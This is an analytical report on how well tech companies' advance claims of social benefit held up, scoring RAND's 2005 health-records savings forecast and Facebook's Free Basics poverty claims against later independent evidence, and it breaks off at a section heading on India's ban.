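# How reliable were tech companies' advance claims of social benefit?

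## What counts as a benefit claim and how to score one

Technology companies often predict that a product will benefit the public when few people have used it yet. Over the past two decades they have promised less traffic, safer roads, cheaper health care and a way out of poverty. A benefit claim is a statement, made by a company or in a study it paid for, that a product will do or is already doing the public measurable good. A pre-deployment claim is a benefit claim made before the product's launch or while it was still spreading. Legislators, city councils and investors often have to act on such claims because hardly anyone outside the company has data at that stage. Years later, economists, safety researchers or government auditors sometimes measure what happened, and the claim can then be checked against the result.

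AI developers are now making claims larger than any of these. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He went further in a November video for investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In the same video, he said that the company that gets the risks right will also be the one society trusts to build the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he conceded many mistakes but judged that Anthropic's "track record validates the overall strategy".

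Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, quoted Amodei as conceding that this failure to deliver was the most accurate criticism of the industry. Constantin also cited a Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021; 10% were more excited. An OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that drug companies constantly deliver advances and people still distrust them. As that reply suggests, reliability is different from trust. It is also easier to study, because many of the promises made by earlier companies have come due. Those promises form a reference class, a set of similar past forecasts whose record helps in judging a new one.

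### Four kinds of statement

Companies mix several kinds of statement, sometimes in one paragraph, and each calls for its own check.

A forecast of an outcome, such as "relics of the past", is about the state of the world, for example fewer deaths, lower bills or a disease gone. A forecast of capability, such as "could cure", is about what a technology will be able to do. The outcome can come many years after the capability. A model might design a working Alzheimer's drug in 2030 while patients wait for trials, a regulator and an insurer willing to pay. Medical experts made roughly this objection to the investor video. TechSpot reported that some of them accept that AI could play an important role against cancer and Alzheimer's but see no chance of a complete cure within ten years, because the trials take so long. The wording of Anthropic's prospectus, its formal document for investors, presumably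 reflects the same distinction. It refers to AI's potential and to "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026), so nobody could use it to hold the company to an outcome.

A report of present fact can be checked immediately. If a carmaker states that its automated cars already crash less often than human drivers, anyone with the crash records and the mileage can check the claim. The usual obstacle is that the company holds the records. Amodei's admission in August was also a report of present fact, but it was unusual because it went against the speaker's interest.

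A promise about conduct concerns what the company itself will do, so the company can't blame a broken one on the difficulty of forecasting. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that he would give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names the four organisations in the pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot looks much more restrictive than the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Aspirations are weaker than promises, and an aspiration without a date is very hard to break. For example, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as an "aspirational north star".

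The distinction matters because a good record on one kind of statement may be weak evidence of reliability on another. Engineers who are excellent at predicting what a machine will do next year can still misjudge how millions of people will use it.

### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

To score a forecast of an outcome, a reader needs a stated quantity, a date, an independent measurement, an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and a clear statement of any conditions attached, but few claims come with all of these.

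Old forecasts are hard to score when they don't define a measurable quantity. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little he could use. A forecast from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which can be checked against the actual figure. A forecast from 1964 had "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988, but it can't be scored without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft notoriously predicted that the iPhone would not get "any significant market share". According to Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, it had 42% of the American smartphone market but 6% of the global market for all mobile phones, so whether the prediction failed depends on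 which market is meant and what share counts as significant.

Claims often lack dates too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run large forecasting tournaments, in which people assign explicit probabilities to well-defined events within fixed periods. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) observed that prominent pundits describe vivid futures without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so their accuracy can't be assessed. He thought this was quite rational of them. A date alone isn't enough, though. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted in November 2026 that major medical advances would come within 18 months. That window closes in May 2028, but people could still honestly disagree then about whether an advance was major.

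An independent measurement is an estimate by people whom the company neither employs nor pays, even if the company supplied the data. The definition allows company data because for many products no other data exist, but this leaves the company some power over what outsiders see. Ideally the forecaster names the deciding source in advance. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives a good example, a yes-or-no question posed on July 1, 2026: will the initial estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter exceed the 0.6% initially published for the first quarter? The Office for National Statistics' August 13 release settles it. Company claims almost never specify a threshold, a source and a date in this way.

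Someone must also go back and check the claim. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies, or their funders, had ever checked the forecasts. Even a check announced in advance may not happen. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a 2020 study that named ten research fields likely to grow exceptionally fast and announced that the predictions would be scored once data through 2021 were available, but a search found no such scoring.

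A conditional forecast can be scored if outsiders can check whether its condition was met. "Hospitals will save this much if 90% of them adopt the system" is a good forecast because outsiders can count the hospitals that adopt it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an earlier essay on AI's benefits, Amodei (2024) sketched the world "if everything goes *right*" and called the contents guesses. That condition is so broad that any disappointment would count as evidence that it wasn't met, so no outcome could prove the forecast wrong.

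### The counterfactual

The counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the product, is the hardest of the five to supply. If road deaths fall by a tenth in the years after a new safety device appears, some of that fall might have come anyway, from better hospitals or a recession that kept people at home. Tetlock credits the economic historian Robert Fogel with seeing that anyone who draws a causal conclusion from history has to assume something about what would have happened if the supposed cause had been different.

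Those assumptions tend to suit the person making them. In the early 1990s Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Most conservatives thought it would, and most liberals thought it wouldn't. The answers tracked ideology so closely that the question could have been used as an item on an ideology scale. There is no reason to expect a company and its critics to do better when they imagine a city without the company's product.

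The choice of baseline can change a result substantially, even when nobody has an ideological stake in it. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) gathers earlier tests of software that plans a building's heating ahead of time. In tests that controlled whole buildings, the average saving was 26% when researchers compared energy use with a computer simulation of the same building under ordinary controls, and 15% when they compared it with real measurements (both averages give more weight to longer studies). The tests covered different buildings, so simulation may not explain the whole gap, and the paper recommends a formal statistical test before concluding that it does. Still, the first average is about 1.7 times the second, and this matters for advance claims because a forecast made before a launch has to rely on a model.

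A randomised trial avoids most of this trouble. Chance decides who gets the product, so the two groups differ at the outset only by luck, which averages out with enough people. The group without the product provides the counterfactual directly. Trials suit products that one person can use without affecting another, such as a writing tool or a medical app. They work badly for a taxi service, because if it causes congestion, people in both groups are affected. Researchers then compare places that got the product early with similar places that got it late instead. They have to argue that outcomes in these places would otherwise have changed in the same way, and critics can always dispute that.

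### The realised ratio

The realised ratio is the measured benefit divided by the claimed benefit, in the same units. A ratio of 1 means the claim was accurate, and a ratio below 0 means the product did harm. Evaluators of energy-saving programmes have long used a similar measure, the "realization rate", which NREL, a US government energy laboratory, defines as the savings an independent evaluator finds divided by the savings claimed.

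Suppose a company announces in 2020 that its leak sensor will cut a town's water use by 20 litres per person per day by 2023 if 90% of homes install one. Average use per person is 150 litres a day in 2020 and 140 in 2023. In a similar town nearby where nobody sold the sensor, use falls from 150 litres to 148 over the same years, so the counterfactual is 148 litres. The measured benefit is therefore 148 − 140 = 8 litres, not the full 10-litre drop, and the realised ratio is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4.

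Now suppose that only 45% of homes installed the sensor. The company could fairly object that the condition in its claim was never met. If savings rise in proportion to the number of sensors, the claim implied 10 litres at that level of adoption, and the ratio becomes 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Both ratios are useful. The 0.8 shows that the sensor worked nearly as well as the company said, but a council that spent money expecting 20 litres will care more about the 0.4, because the town got only 40% of that benefit.

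Any error in the measurement carries over into the ratio. If a company claimed 20 litres and evaluators estimate 8, give or take 4, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio can't be calculated if the company gave no number.

Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Unlike the realised ratio, the Brier score rewards forecasters for stating their uncertainty accurately, but it can't be used for most benefit claims because companies seldom attach a probability to them.

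### Five verdicts

A verdict covers the claims for which no ratio exists and makes the rest easier to compare.

| Verdict | When it applies | In the leak-sensor example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The measured benefit reaches the claim, or misses it by no more than the margin of error | 19 litres saved, give or take 2 |
| Partly met | The benefit is real but clearly smaller than the claim, or reached only some of the people the company had in mind | 8 litres saved, give or take 4 |
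| Not met | The date has passed and outsiders find no benefit that they can tell apart from zero | 1 litre saved, give or take 3 |
| Reversed | Outsiders find harm on the measure that the company said would improve | Use is 5 litres higher than it would have been, give or take 2 |
| Not yet testable | The date lies ahead, the condition has not come true, or no outsider has an adequate measurement | It is still 2021 |

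If a study is so imprecise that its margin of error includes both zero and the full claimed benefit, the claim counts as "not yet testable". Otherwise, a company could earn a "met" from bad data. Amodei's forecast about cancer and Alzheimer's is also "not yet testable", because its date is 2036. Scorers can then use data from death registries, but they will first have to decide how rare a disease must be to count as a relic and how far medicine would have advanced without AI.

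### Which claims have a record

A claim qualifies if a company, or a study it paid for, made it, it is measurable, and outsiders have since produced evidence on it. The eight groups of claims that qualify concern electronic health records, Facebook's free internet service, the effects of Uber and Lyft on cities, the earnings of app-based drivers, Amazon's warehouse robots, automated driving, AI coding tools, and AI's effect on emissions.

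These are not a random sample of benefit claims, and no full list exists to sample from. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts, while writers who don't believe in it list a few disasters. Including claims that held up partly guards against this, but it can't correct for what researchers choose to study. A well-known failure attracts economists and journalists, while a product that does what its maker said may attract no one, so the measured cases probably look worse than benefit claims as a whole. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a product that flops within a year disappears, along with its maker's forecast, before anyone can evaluate it. Even if most of the eight groups disappointed, it would not follow that most benefit claims do. The cases are better evidence of how large the misses can be and how they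 happen. Any discount, meaning the reduction a reader applies to a new claim in light of the record, has to allow for the uncertainty about how representative these cases are.

The claims are also harder to compare because companies made several of them while expanding a product that already had many users, rather than before its launch. A company at that stage has its own figures and should forecast better than one with only a prototype, so a miss is harder to excuse. Each claim therefore appears with its date.

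## Electronic health records and the $81 billion saving

An electronic health record replaces a patient's paper file with one that doctors can search, update and, if their systems connect, send to each other. Most American patients still had paper files in 2005, when researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, forecast that a nationwide switch could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox paid for the study, so its forecast counts as a company claim of benefit. Cerner and General Electric sold records systems to hospitals and doctors, and Cerner's revenue rose from $1 billion in 2005 to a projected $3 billion in 2013, according to The New York Times' *Electronic Records Systems Have Not Reduced Health Costs, Report Says* (2013). The systems were still spreading at the time of the forecast, when 20 to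 25% of hospitals had one of some kind.

### How RAND reached the figure

In their public summary, *Health Information Technology*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) estimated that efficiency, meaning doing the same work with fewer resources, would save about $77 billion a year. Most of the remaining $4 billion would come from avoiding adverse drug events, such as allergic reactions and wrong doses.

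The researchers built the efficiency figure from small studies. Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005), in *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, searched journals and unpublished reports for ten kinds of savings, five in hospitals and five in doctors' offices, and scaled each up to the whole country. The largest savings came from shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and more economical use of drugs. The team then assumed that adoption would proceed as it had for information technology in other industries and reach 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices after 15 years.

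Some of these extrapolations relied on little evidence. To estimate savings from shorter hospital stays, the team averaged the results of three studies and assumed that costs would fall in proportion to the days saved. Two of the studies covered a single hospital each, and they found stays 5% and 30% shorter. The third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs under pressure from insurers. These details come from *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008), a review by the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of legislation for Congress.

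The $81 billion figure also applies only to the end of the 15 years, when adoption is nearly complete. Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told a Senate committee that the systems would cost about $8 billion a year, or $120 billion in all, and would save about $510 billion after those costs. Savings before costs would therefore total about $630 billion, an average of $42 billion a year. The 2005 summary made this easy to miss, because it described efficiency savings that "could average over $77 billion per year" if most hospitals and doctors adopted the technology.

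### Potential and expected savings

The RAND team called its estimate a potential saving. Its definition of "potential" assumed that hospitals and doctors would adopt the systems widely and use them effectively, that the systems would be interoperable (able to exchange usable data), and that health care itself would change appropriately. The team wrote that its estimates were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen".

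An expected saving is a different quantity, because it allows for the chance that the conditions fail:

expected saving = p × (saving if the conditions hold) + (1 − p) × (saving if they don't)

Here p is the probability that the conditions hold. Suppose, with invented odds, that a legislator sees a one-in-four chance of saving the full $80 billion and otherwise expects a saving of $10 billion. The expected saving is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 10 = $27.5 billion, about a third of the potential. RAND published ranges for the size of each benefit but no probability that the conditions would be met.

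RAND's own summary listed several good reasons to make p low. Vendors faced no market pressure to build systems that could exchange data. Hospitals and doctors would pay for the systems while insurers and patients gained most of the benefit. A hospital that used its system to prevent drug errors would fill fewer beds and lose income. Hillestad and colleagues presented these obstacles as reasons for government to act, and their headline figure depended on someone overcoming them.

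The Congressional Budget Office concluded that RAND had measured the technology's potential impact, not its likely impact. It also objected that RAND had left out studies that found no saving or a loss. RAND's reason was that such results probably reflected ineffective or unfinished implementation. That is hard to defend, because if researchers attribute every disappointing result to poor use, the evidence can't show whether ordinary hospitals are likely to use the systems well.

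RAND replied in *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs* that its figure was "probably an underestimate", because it omitted gains from simpler billing, better research data and improved care for chronic illness. RAND assumed that systems that caused errors would not spread, and it invited critics to rerun its published models with other assumptions. Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that many of the omitted gains would also require changes far beyond adopting health IT. His main concerns were the question RAND had asked and how people were using the answer in the policy debate. He did not object to the study's corporate funding.

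Orszag's strongest point was that RAND compared near-universal adoption with the level in 2004, even though adoption was going to grow anyway. The savings from a new law would come only from the extra adoption it caused. Hillestad's Senate testimony shows how much this matters. He had modelled a subsidy of $1.50 per patient visit, paid to doctors for three years, and found that it would cost about $2 billion and save about $16 billion over 15 years. That is an excellent return, but it averages roughly $1 billion a year, a figure much more useful to a legislator weighing such a subsidy than the $80 billion.

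### What the 2009 subsidies paid for

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in 2009. The New York Times reported that the RAND study helped persuade Congress and the Obama administration to authorise the Act's funding, which Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* (2013) put at $27 billion.

Hospitals and doctors earned the payments by installing certified systems and showing "meaningful use" of them, which meant performing listed tasks such as managing medication electronically. They did not have to show that costs had fallen. Adoption rose rapidly during the programme, and by 2017 more than 95% of hospitals outside the federal system reported having certified technology, according to *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs*.

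RAND had recommended payments for using certified, interoperable systems, and had warned that piecemeal adoption might make a common standard harder to reach because incompatible systems are expensive to replace. According to *Financialization through Health IT, Part I* (Batt and Appelbaum, 2025), Congress did not mandate interoperability standards for developers until 2016, the final regulations appeared in 2020, and those for a national exchange framework followed in 2024. By then hospitals had spent years building their work around systems that didn't connect well.

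### The 2013 reassessment

In January 2013, two RAND researchers, Spencer Jones and Arthur Kellermann, who had not worked on the original forecast, revisited it in the journal *Health Affairs*. *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013) checked the forecast's 2005 conditions one at a time. About 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals were using at least a basic system, far short of 90%. The leading systems were not designed to exchange data, so a record worked more like one airline's frequent-flier card than a bank card that any cash machine accepts. Few doctors liked the software. Most insurers still paid a fee for each service, so a clinic that eliminated unnecessary tests could lose revenue, and many providers had not reorganised their work around the new tools.

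Kellermann and Jones concluded that the predictions had not come true, and they blamed the design and use of the systems rather than their colleagues' analysis. They argued that the benefits should follow once the conditions for them were met. That defence is hard to reconcile with a New York Times report that RAND now considered the $81 billion overstated. Their explanations are plausible, but they had no example of a whole country that had met the conditions and saved the money. They were also writing only eight years into a 15-year forecast, and early in the subsidy programme. By July 2012 the government had paid out almost $6.6 billion in incentives, according to ITIF's *Health IT in 2013* (2013).

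News coverage of the reassessment often featured the rise in annual health spending. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information Technology* (2013) noted that spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast, from about $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. That growth doesn't refute the forecast, which was about spending relative to what it would otherwise have been. If electronic records had been saving the full $81 billion in 2013, spending without them would have been about $2.88 trillion, and the published totals would still have risen by $800 billion. The New York Times pointed out that an ageing population, costly new treatments and greater use of medical services all pushed spending up over the same years. RAND officials told the newspaper that they had not tried to estimate the effect of electronic records in dollars.

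### What outsiders measured after adoption

To get that figure, researchers had to compare hospitals or towns that adopted electronic records with others that didn't. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2012) followed thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009 and examined how each hospital's operating costs changed after adoption, using other hospitals to account for general trends. It found no statistically significant fall in costs on average, and in many versions of the analysis costs rose.

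The average combined opposite results in different areas. In areas where local industry used computers intensively, costs fell by 3.4% from three years after a hospital adopted a basic system. Elsewhere they rose by up to 4%. Dranove and colleagues attribute the difference to the work of fitting software to an organisation, which costs less where skilled people are easy to hire. They point out that computers took years to raise productivity in other industries too. Their data end before the subsidies began, so the study can't show what happened once nearly every hospital had a system.

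Doctors' offices did somewhat better in a Massachusetts programme that subsidised records for 806 clinicians in three communities. Adler-Milstein, Salzberg and Franz (2013) compared their patients' costs with those in six communities that had applied unsuccessfully. Costs for care outside hospital grew more slowly in the three communities, for a projected saving equal to 3.1% of total cost per patient. RAND had expected doctors' offices to save only about 1% of national health spending, a quarter of its total forecast saving of 4%, so this result looks better than promised. However, the projected saving excludes the cost of the systems, and the three communities had help with installation that most clinics never got. The change in total cost, including hospital care, was not statistically significant. Its margin of error ran from a saving of about 15% to a rise of 1%, a range that includes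 both no saving and the full saving RAND had forecast.

More recent work suggests that results depend heavily on which vendor's system a hospital uses. Lin and Olson (2025), in *Reassessing the impact of health IT*, found that hospitals using certain vendors cut costs by 3.1 to 4.7%. With other vendors, hospitals saw higher costs, worse care or no significant effect. The government had by then spent more than $24.8 billion to encourage adoption in hospitals, and Lin and Olson saw little evidence that the money had produced the expected efficiencies.

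Good evidence supports RAND's condition about connected systems. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) used American Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to study pairs of hospitals that came to share a vendor, which makes exchanging records easier. Charges for patients transferred between the two hospitals fell by 3.7%, and readmissions among patients referred from one to the other fell by 11%. These savings were confined to patients who moved between hospitals, and most exchanges still worked poorly. In 2022, only 8% of primary care doctors found it very easy to use information from an organisation with a different vendor, compared with 38% when the vendor was the same.

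The evidence on safety is more encouraging than the evidence on cost. *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs?* (2013) found that in Florida, the odds of an adverse drug event were 63% lower in hospitals that had adopted all five of the medication functions in the subsidy rules than in hospitals with none. Hospitals that adopt everything may be more careful in other ways, so the software probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Even if it did, the savings from avoided harm would cover only 22% of the technology's cost. RAND had also suggested that better prevention and management of chronic disease could double its projected savings. A Danish study of patients with type 2 diabetes, *Evaluation of an Electronic Health Record System With a Disease Management Program*, tested something close to that idea and found that total health costs changed by −0.1%,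 with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

The forecast may have been most wrong about clinicians' time, although the evidence is harder to convert into dollars. RAND assumed that nurses would spend less time on administration. In their review of three decades of research, Batt and Appelbaum describe doctors and nurses having more data to enter, and doctors finishing their notes at home in the evening. Both are critics of financial firms' role in health care, but they fairly point out that few studies include the full cost of upgrades, training and lost time, so most make the systems look cheaper than they are.

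### The verdict

RAND's 15-year period began in 2004 and ended in 2019, and no independent measurement shows a national saving anywhere near $81 billion a year. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* found many studies of benefits in particular settings but none that showed a favourable effect across the industry. The claim was **not met** as a forecast of national savings, which is how it was used to argue for the subsidies. The much smaller part of the claim, about drug safety, was **partly met**.

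The defence of RAND's forecast is that it was conditional and the conditions were never met. That is true, and on that reading the claim is **not yet testable**. Hospital adoption passed 90%, but the systems still connect poorly. However, the other conditions, "used effectively" and "appropriate changes in health care", have no threshold, so a defender can always say that hospitals haven't met them yet. The defence is also stronger for RAND's researchers than for anyone who quoted the $81 billion as a reason to spend public money, because the figure only supports that spending if the conditions are likely to hold.

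A rough realised ratio can be calculated for hospitals, though not for the whole forecast. RAND expected hospitals to provide three-quarters of the efficiency saving, or about $60 billion a year. Hospital care accounts for roughly a third of American health spending, so the forecast implied a cut of about 9% in hospital costs. The average hospital studied by Dranove and colleagues saved nothing measurable, a ratio of about 0. The hospitals that did save, because of their location or vendor, cut costs by 3 to 5%, a ratio between a third and a half.

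## Facebook's free internet service and the promise to reduce poverty

In February 2014 Facebook published a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte, which it had hired to estimate the benefits of giving people in poor countries as much access to the internet as people in rich ones. Only 2.7 billion of the world's 7 billion people were online, and Facebook had launched a partnership called Internet.org to connect the rest. Facebook makes money by showing advertisements to people who are online, so, like the sponsors of RAND's study of health records, it stood to gain if others acted on the forecast.

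Deloitte's *Value of connectivity* covered Africa, Latin America, India and South and East Asia. It forecast that raising internet access there to the level of developed countries, about three-quarters of the population, would add $2.2 trillion to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces), create more than 140 million jobs and lift 160 million people out of extreme poverty. In 2016 Strategy&, a consulting business within PwC, prepared a second forecast for Facebook, *Connecting the world*. It assumed that everyone would be online by 2020, and forecast a gain of $6.7 trillion, with 500 million people lifted out of poverty.

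### From access to poverty

Deloitte's forecast depends on several steps. People who get internet access must use it in ways that make them or their employers more productive, by as much as 25% in the long run. Higher productivity must then speed up growth. Deloitte expected the GDP growth rate to rise by 72%, so a country growing at 5% a year would grow at 8.6%. This growth must create jobs and raise incomes, by up to $600 per person a year, and enough of that income must reach the very poor.

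The forecasts are weakest in their last step, from economic growth to poverty reduction. The extreme poverty line was then $1.25 a day, or about $456 a year. An extra $600 for everyone would have ended extreme poverty in these regions, but Deloitte forecast that only 160 million people out of roughly a billion would escape it, so it can't have expected the poorest to gain anything like $600 each. The extra output comes to about $13,750 for each person leaving poverty in Deloitte's forecast and $13,400 in Strategy&'s. In both, most of the gain goes to other people, and poverty falls as a by-product of general growth.

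Strategy& based its growth estimate on six years of data from 120 countries. It used a production function, an equation that relates a country's output to what goes into making it, and added internet use as an ingredient. A simple version is:

output = A × K^α × L^β × e^(γ × share of people online)

K is capital, L is labour, A covers everything else that affects output, and α and β measure how much capital and labour affect it. The forecast depends on γ, the effect of the internet. With an invented γ of 0.2, raising the share of people online from 44%, the world figure at the start of 2016, to 100% increases output by about 12%. But rich countries also buy more internet access because they are rich. If half of the measured γ reflects that, the true gain is about 6%. The equation also assumes that connecting the last remote village increases output as much as connecting a city did.

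Strategy& wrote that universal access "could" expand output by $6.7 trillion, and warned readers to use its report only to study the barriers to internet adoption. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to add $6.7 trillion to the global economy* later dropped this caution, stating that connecting everyone "would" add that amount and lift 500 million people out of poverty.

### What Facebook offered

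Facebook's best-known product for bringing people online was an app, first called Internet.org and later Free Basics. Participating mobile operators let their customers visit selected websites without paying for data, a practice known as zero-rating. When the app launched in India in February 2015, customers of Reliance Communications in six states got "more than three dozen services", including news, maternal health and local jobs, according to Facebook's *Internet.org App Now Available in India* (2015). Websites had to meet Facebook's technical rules, which kept pages small enough for cheap phones and excluded video. Users still needed a phone, a signal and an account with a participating operator.

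Facebook's free service offered a few dozen simplified websites. However many people used it, it fell far short of the internet access that both forecasts assumed. Deloitte had estimated the effect of giving firms, schools and individuals the kind of access that people in rich countries have.

Facebook responded that Free Basics led people to the full internet. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in December 2015 that 15 million people had come online through the programme and that half of those using it to go online for the first time paid for the full internet within 30 days. "So the data is clear", he concluded, as quoted by Fortune (2015). If he was right, the free websites only had to attract people who would otherwise have stayed offline and lead them to the full internet, without raising anyone's income themselves.

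Facebook's own research suggested that the service would bring few people online. In surveys of 11 countries, reported in Facebook's *State of Connectivity 2015* (2016), more than two-thirds of unconnected people did not understand what the internet was. Cheaper data and rising incomes had made a basic data plan affordable to 500 million more people in 2014. The number of internet users was expected to grow by about 300 million in 2015, so Zuckerberg's figure of 15 million would equal about 5% of one year's growth, even if none of them would have come online otherwise.

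Strategy& likewise treated free access as one of ten ways to connect the world. It estimated that free or subsidised trials could help 500 million people "discover" the internet (the same number as in its poverty estimate, apparently by coincidence). Replacing old mobile networks could make the internet affordable for almost 2 billion. Data prices needed to fall by about 90% on average, and free access to a few websites does not lower the price of using the others.

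### How many users were new to the internet?

About three months after the launch, Facebook's free service had 800,000 users in India, and about 20% of them had not previously been active on mobile data, a spokesperson said in NDTV's *Internet.org Has 800,000 Users in India, Says Facebook*. That is about 160,000 people, in a country where Facebook counted more than a billion unconnected. Some of the 160,000 may have used the internet before in a café or over Wi-Fi.

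The largest outside survey found a lower share. The Alliance for Affordable Internet's *Mobile Data Services* (2016) surveyed 1,000 mobile internet users in each of eight countries: Bangladesh, Colombia, Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines. Only about 10%, or roughly 800 people, had ever used a zero-rated plan. Of those, 12%, or roughly 100 people, had first come online through one, with higher shares in India (15%) and Peru (22%). These plans included Wikipedia's and Twitter's, so the figure isn't specific to Free Basics. Engadget's *Case study finds the drawbacks of Facebook's 'free' internet* wrongly described all 8,000 respondents as Free Basics users.

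With 800 respondents, chance would move the 12% by only about 2 percentage points either way. The choice of respondents matters more, because mobile internet users in these countries are richer and better educated than their neighbours. The alliance acknowledged that a survey of poor or rural people might have found more use of free plans. People answered in their phone's browser, so the survey may also have missed anyone who could open only the free websites. The Web Foundation, the alliance's parent organisation, replied in *The data packages users really want* (2016) that even doubling the figures would not make zero-rating a major tool for bringing people online. That seems right for the population as a whole, though it is less informative about the poorest users.

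As far as the public record shows, Facebook employees did not dispute the result. Ebele Okobi of Facebook welcomed it on a Kenyan mailing list. She sat on the alliance's advisory board and disclosed that Facebook supported the organisation. The survey is therefore not fully independent of the company, although this makes an unflattering result more believable. In *Digging into the data*, Okobi (2016) emphasised a different finding, that 28% of zero-rating users had moved entirely to paid plans and another 35% used both. She took this as evidence against the fear that free websites would trap people in a "walled garden", a small part of the internet that Facebook controlled. She added that zero-rating was "not magic" and that infrastructure and policy were critical.

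Zuckerberg claimed that half of new users paid for the full internet within a month. The survey's finding that 63% were on paid plans can't confirm this, because his figure covers only newcomers and most people in the survey were online before they tried a free plan. Many of them had probably been paying already. Outsiders had no legal right to see the records behind his figure. If it is correct and 12 to 20% of users were newcomers, then 6 to 10 of every 100 users were newcomers who paid within a month. Some of them would have bought data anyway, and one small purchase may have been enough to count as paying.

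Focus groups suggest why the share of newcomers was low. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, paid research groups to run nearly 80 of them in seven countries. Participants typically had full internet access already and used free websites to save money, as they also did by switching between SIM cards or waiting for a bus with Wi-Fi. Outside India, where zero-rating was by then illegal, the researchers found that people were not coming online through it. But some poor users in Peru and Rwanda, and some rural users in Myanmar, did much of their browsing inside the free services, so Okobi's reassurance doesn't hold for everyone. Mozilla campaigns for a rival model of subsidised access, and focus groups can't measure how common a behaviour is, but the findings agree with the survey's.

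### Speed, language and content

Computer scientists Sen, Ahmad and colleagues then tested the service itself in *Inside the Walled Garden*, placing their own websites on Free Basics and visiting them from phones in Pakistan and South Africa. They controlled both ends of the connection, so they could find out where it slowed down. Free Basics performed 4 to 12 times worse than the paid equivalent. Data took longer routes, and both Facebook and the mobile operators limited speeds.

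Singh, Nanda and colleagues (2017), an overlapping team, judged Facebook more favorably on other points in a shorter paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Facebook's Free Basics Program*. They counted 200 to 450 services across Bangladesh, Pakistan and South Africa, far more than at the Indian launch, and thought some of those on health and education were excellent. Facebook gave only technical feedback on the websites they submitted, which eases the concern that it would choose services to serve its own interests. Their simple news page drew 49,200 visitors in about four months. Some had basic phones and others had expensive ones, so the service reached its intended users along with many people who could probably afford data.

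Global Voices, a nonprofit network of writers and activists, had contributors try the app in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines in spring 2017. They found no email service, little on local issues and many corporate services from the United States and Britain. In Pakistan and the Philippines, where people speak many languages, the app came in only one local language. Singh and colleagues had found that most services were specific to one country, but a service made for Pakistan is still of little use to a farmer who can't read its language.

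Facebook objected that the study came from "a small group of Global Voices contributors in only a handful of countries" and did not reflect the experience of millions of users, Grigonis reported for the technology site Digital Trends. (Engadget printed the same objection just after describing the 8,000-person survey, so some readers may have thought Facebook was responding to the survey.) The objection is fair for questions about how satisfied users were, but it carries little weight on whether the app has email or which languages it offers, since one person with a phone can check those.

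### India's ban and the later programme

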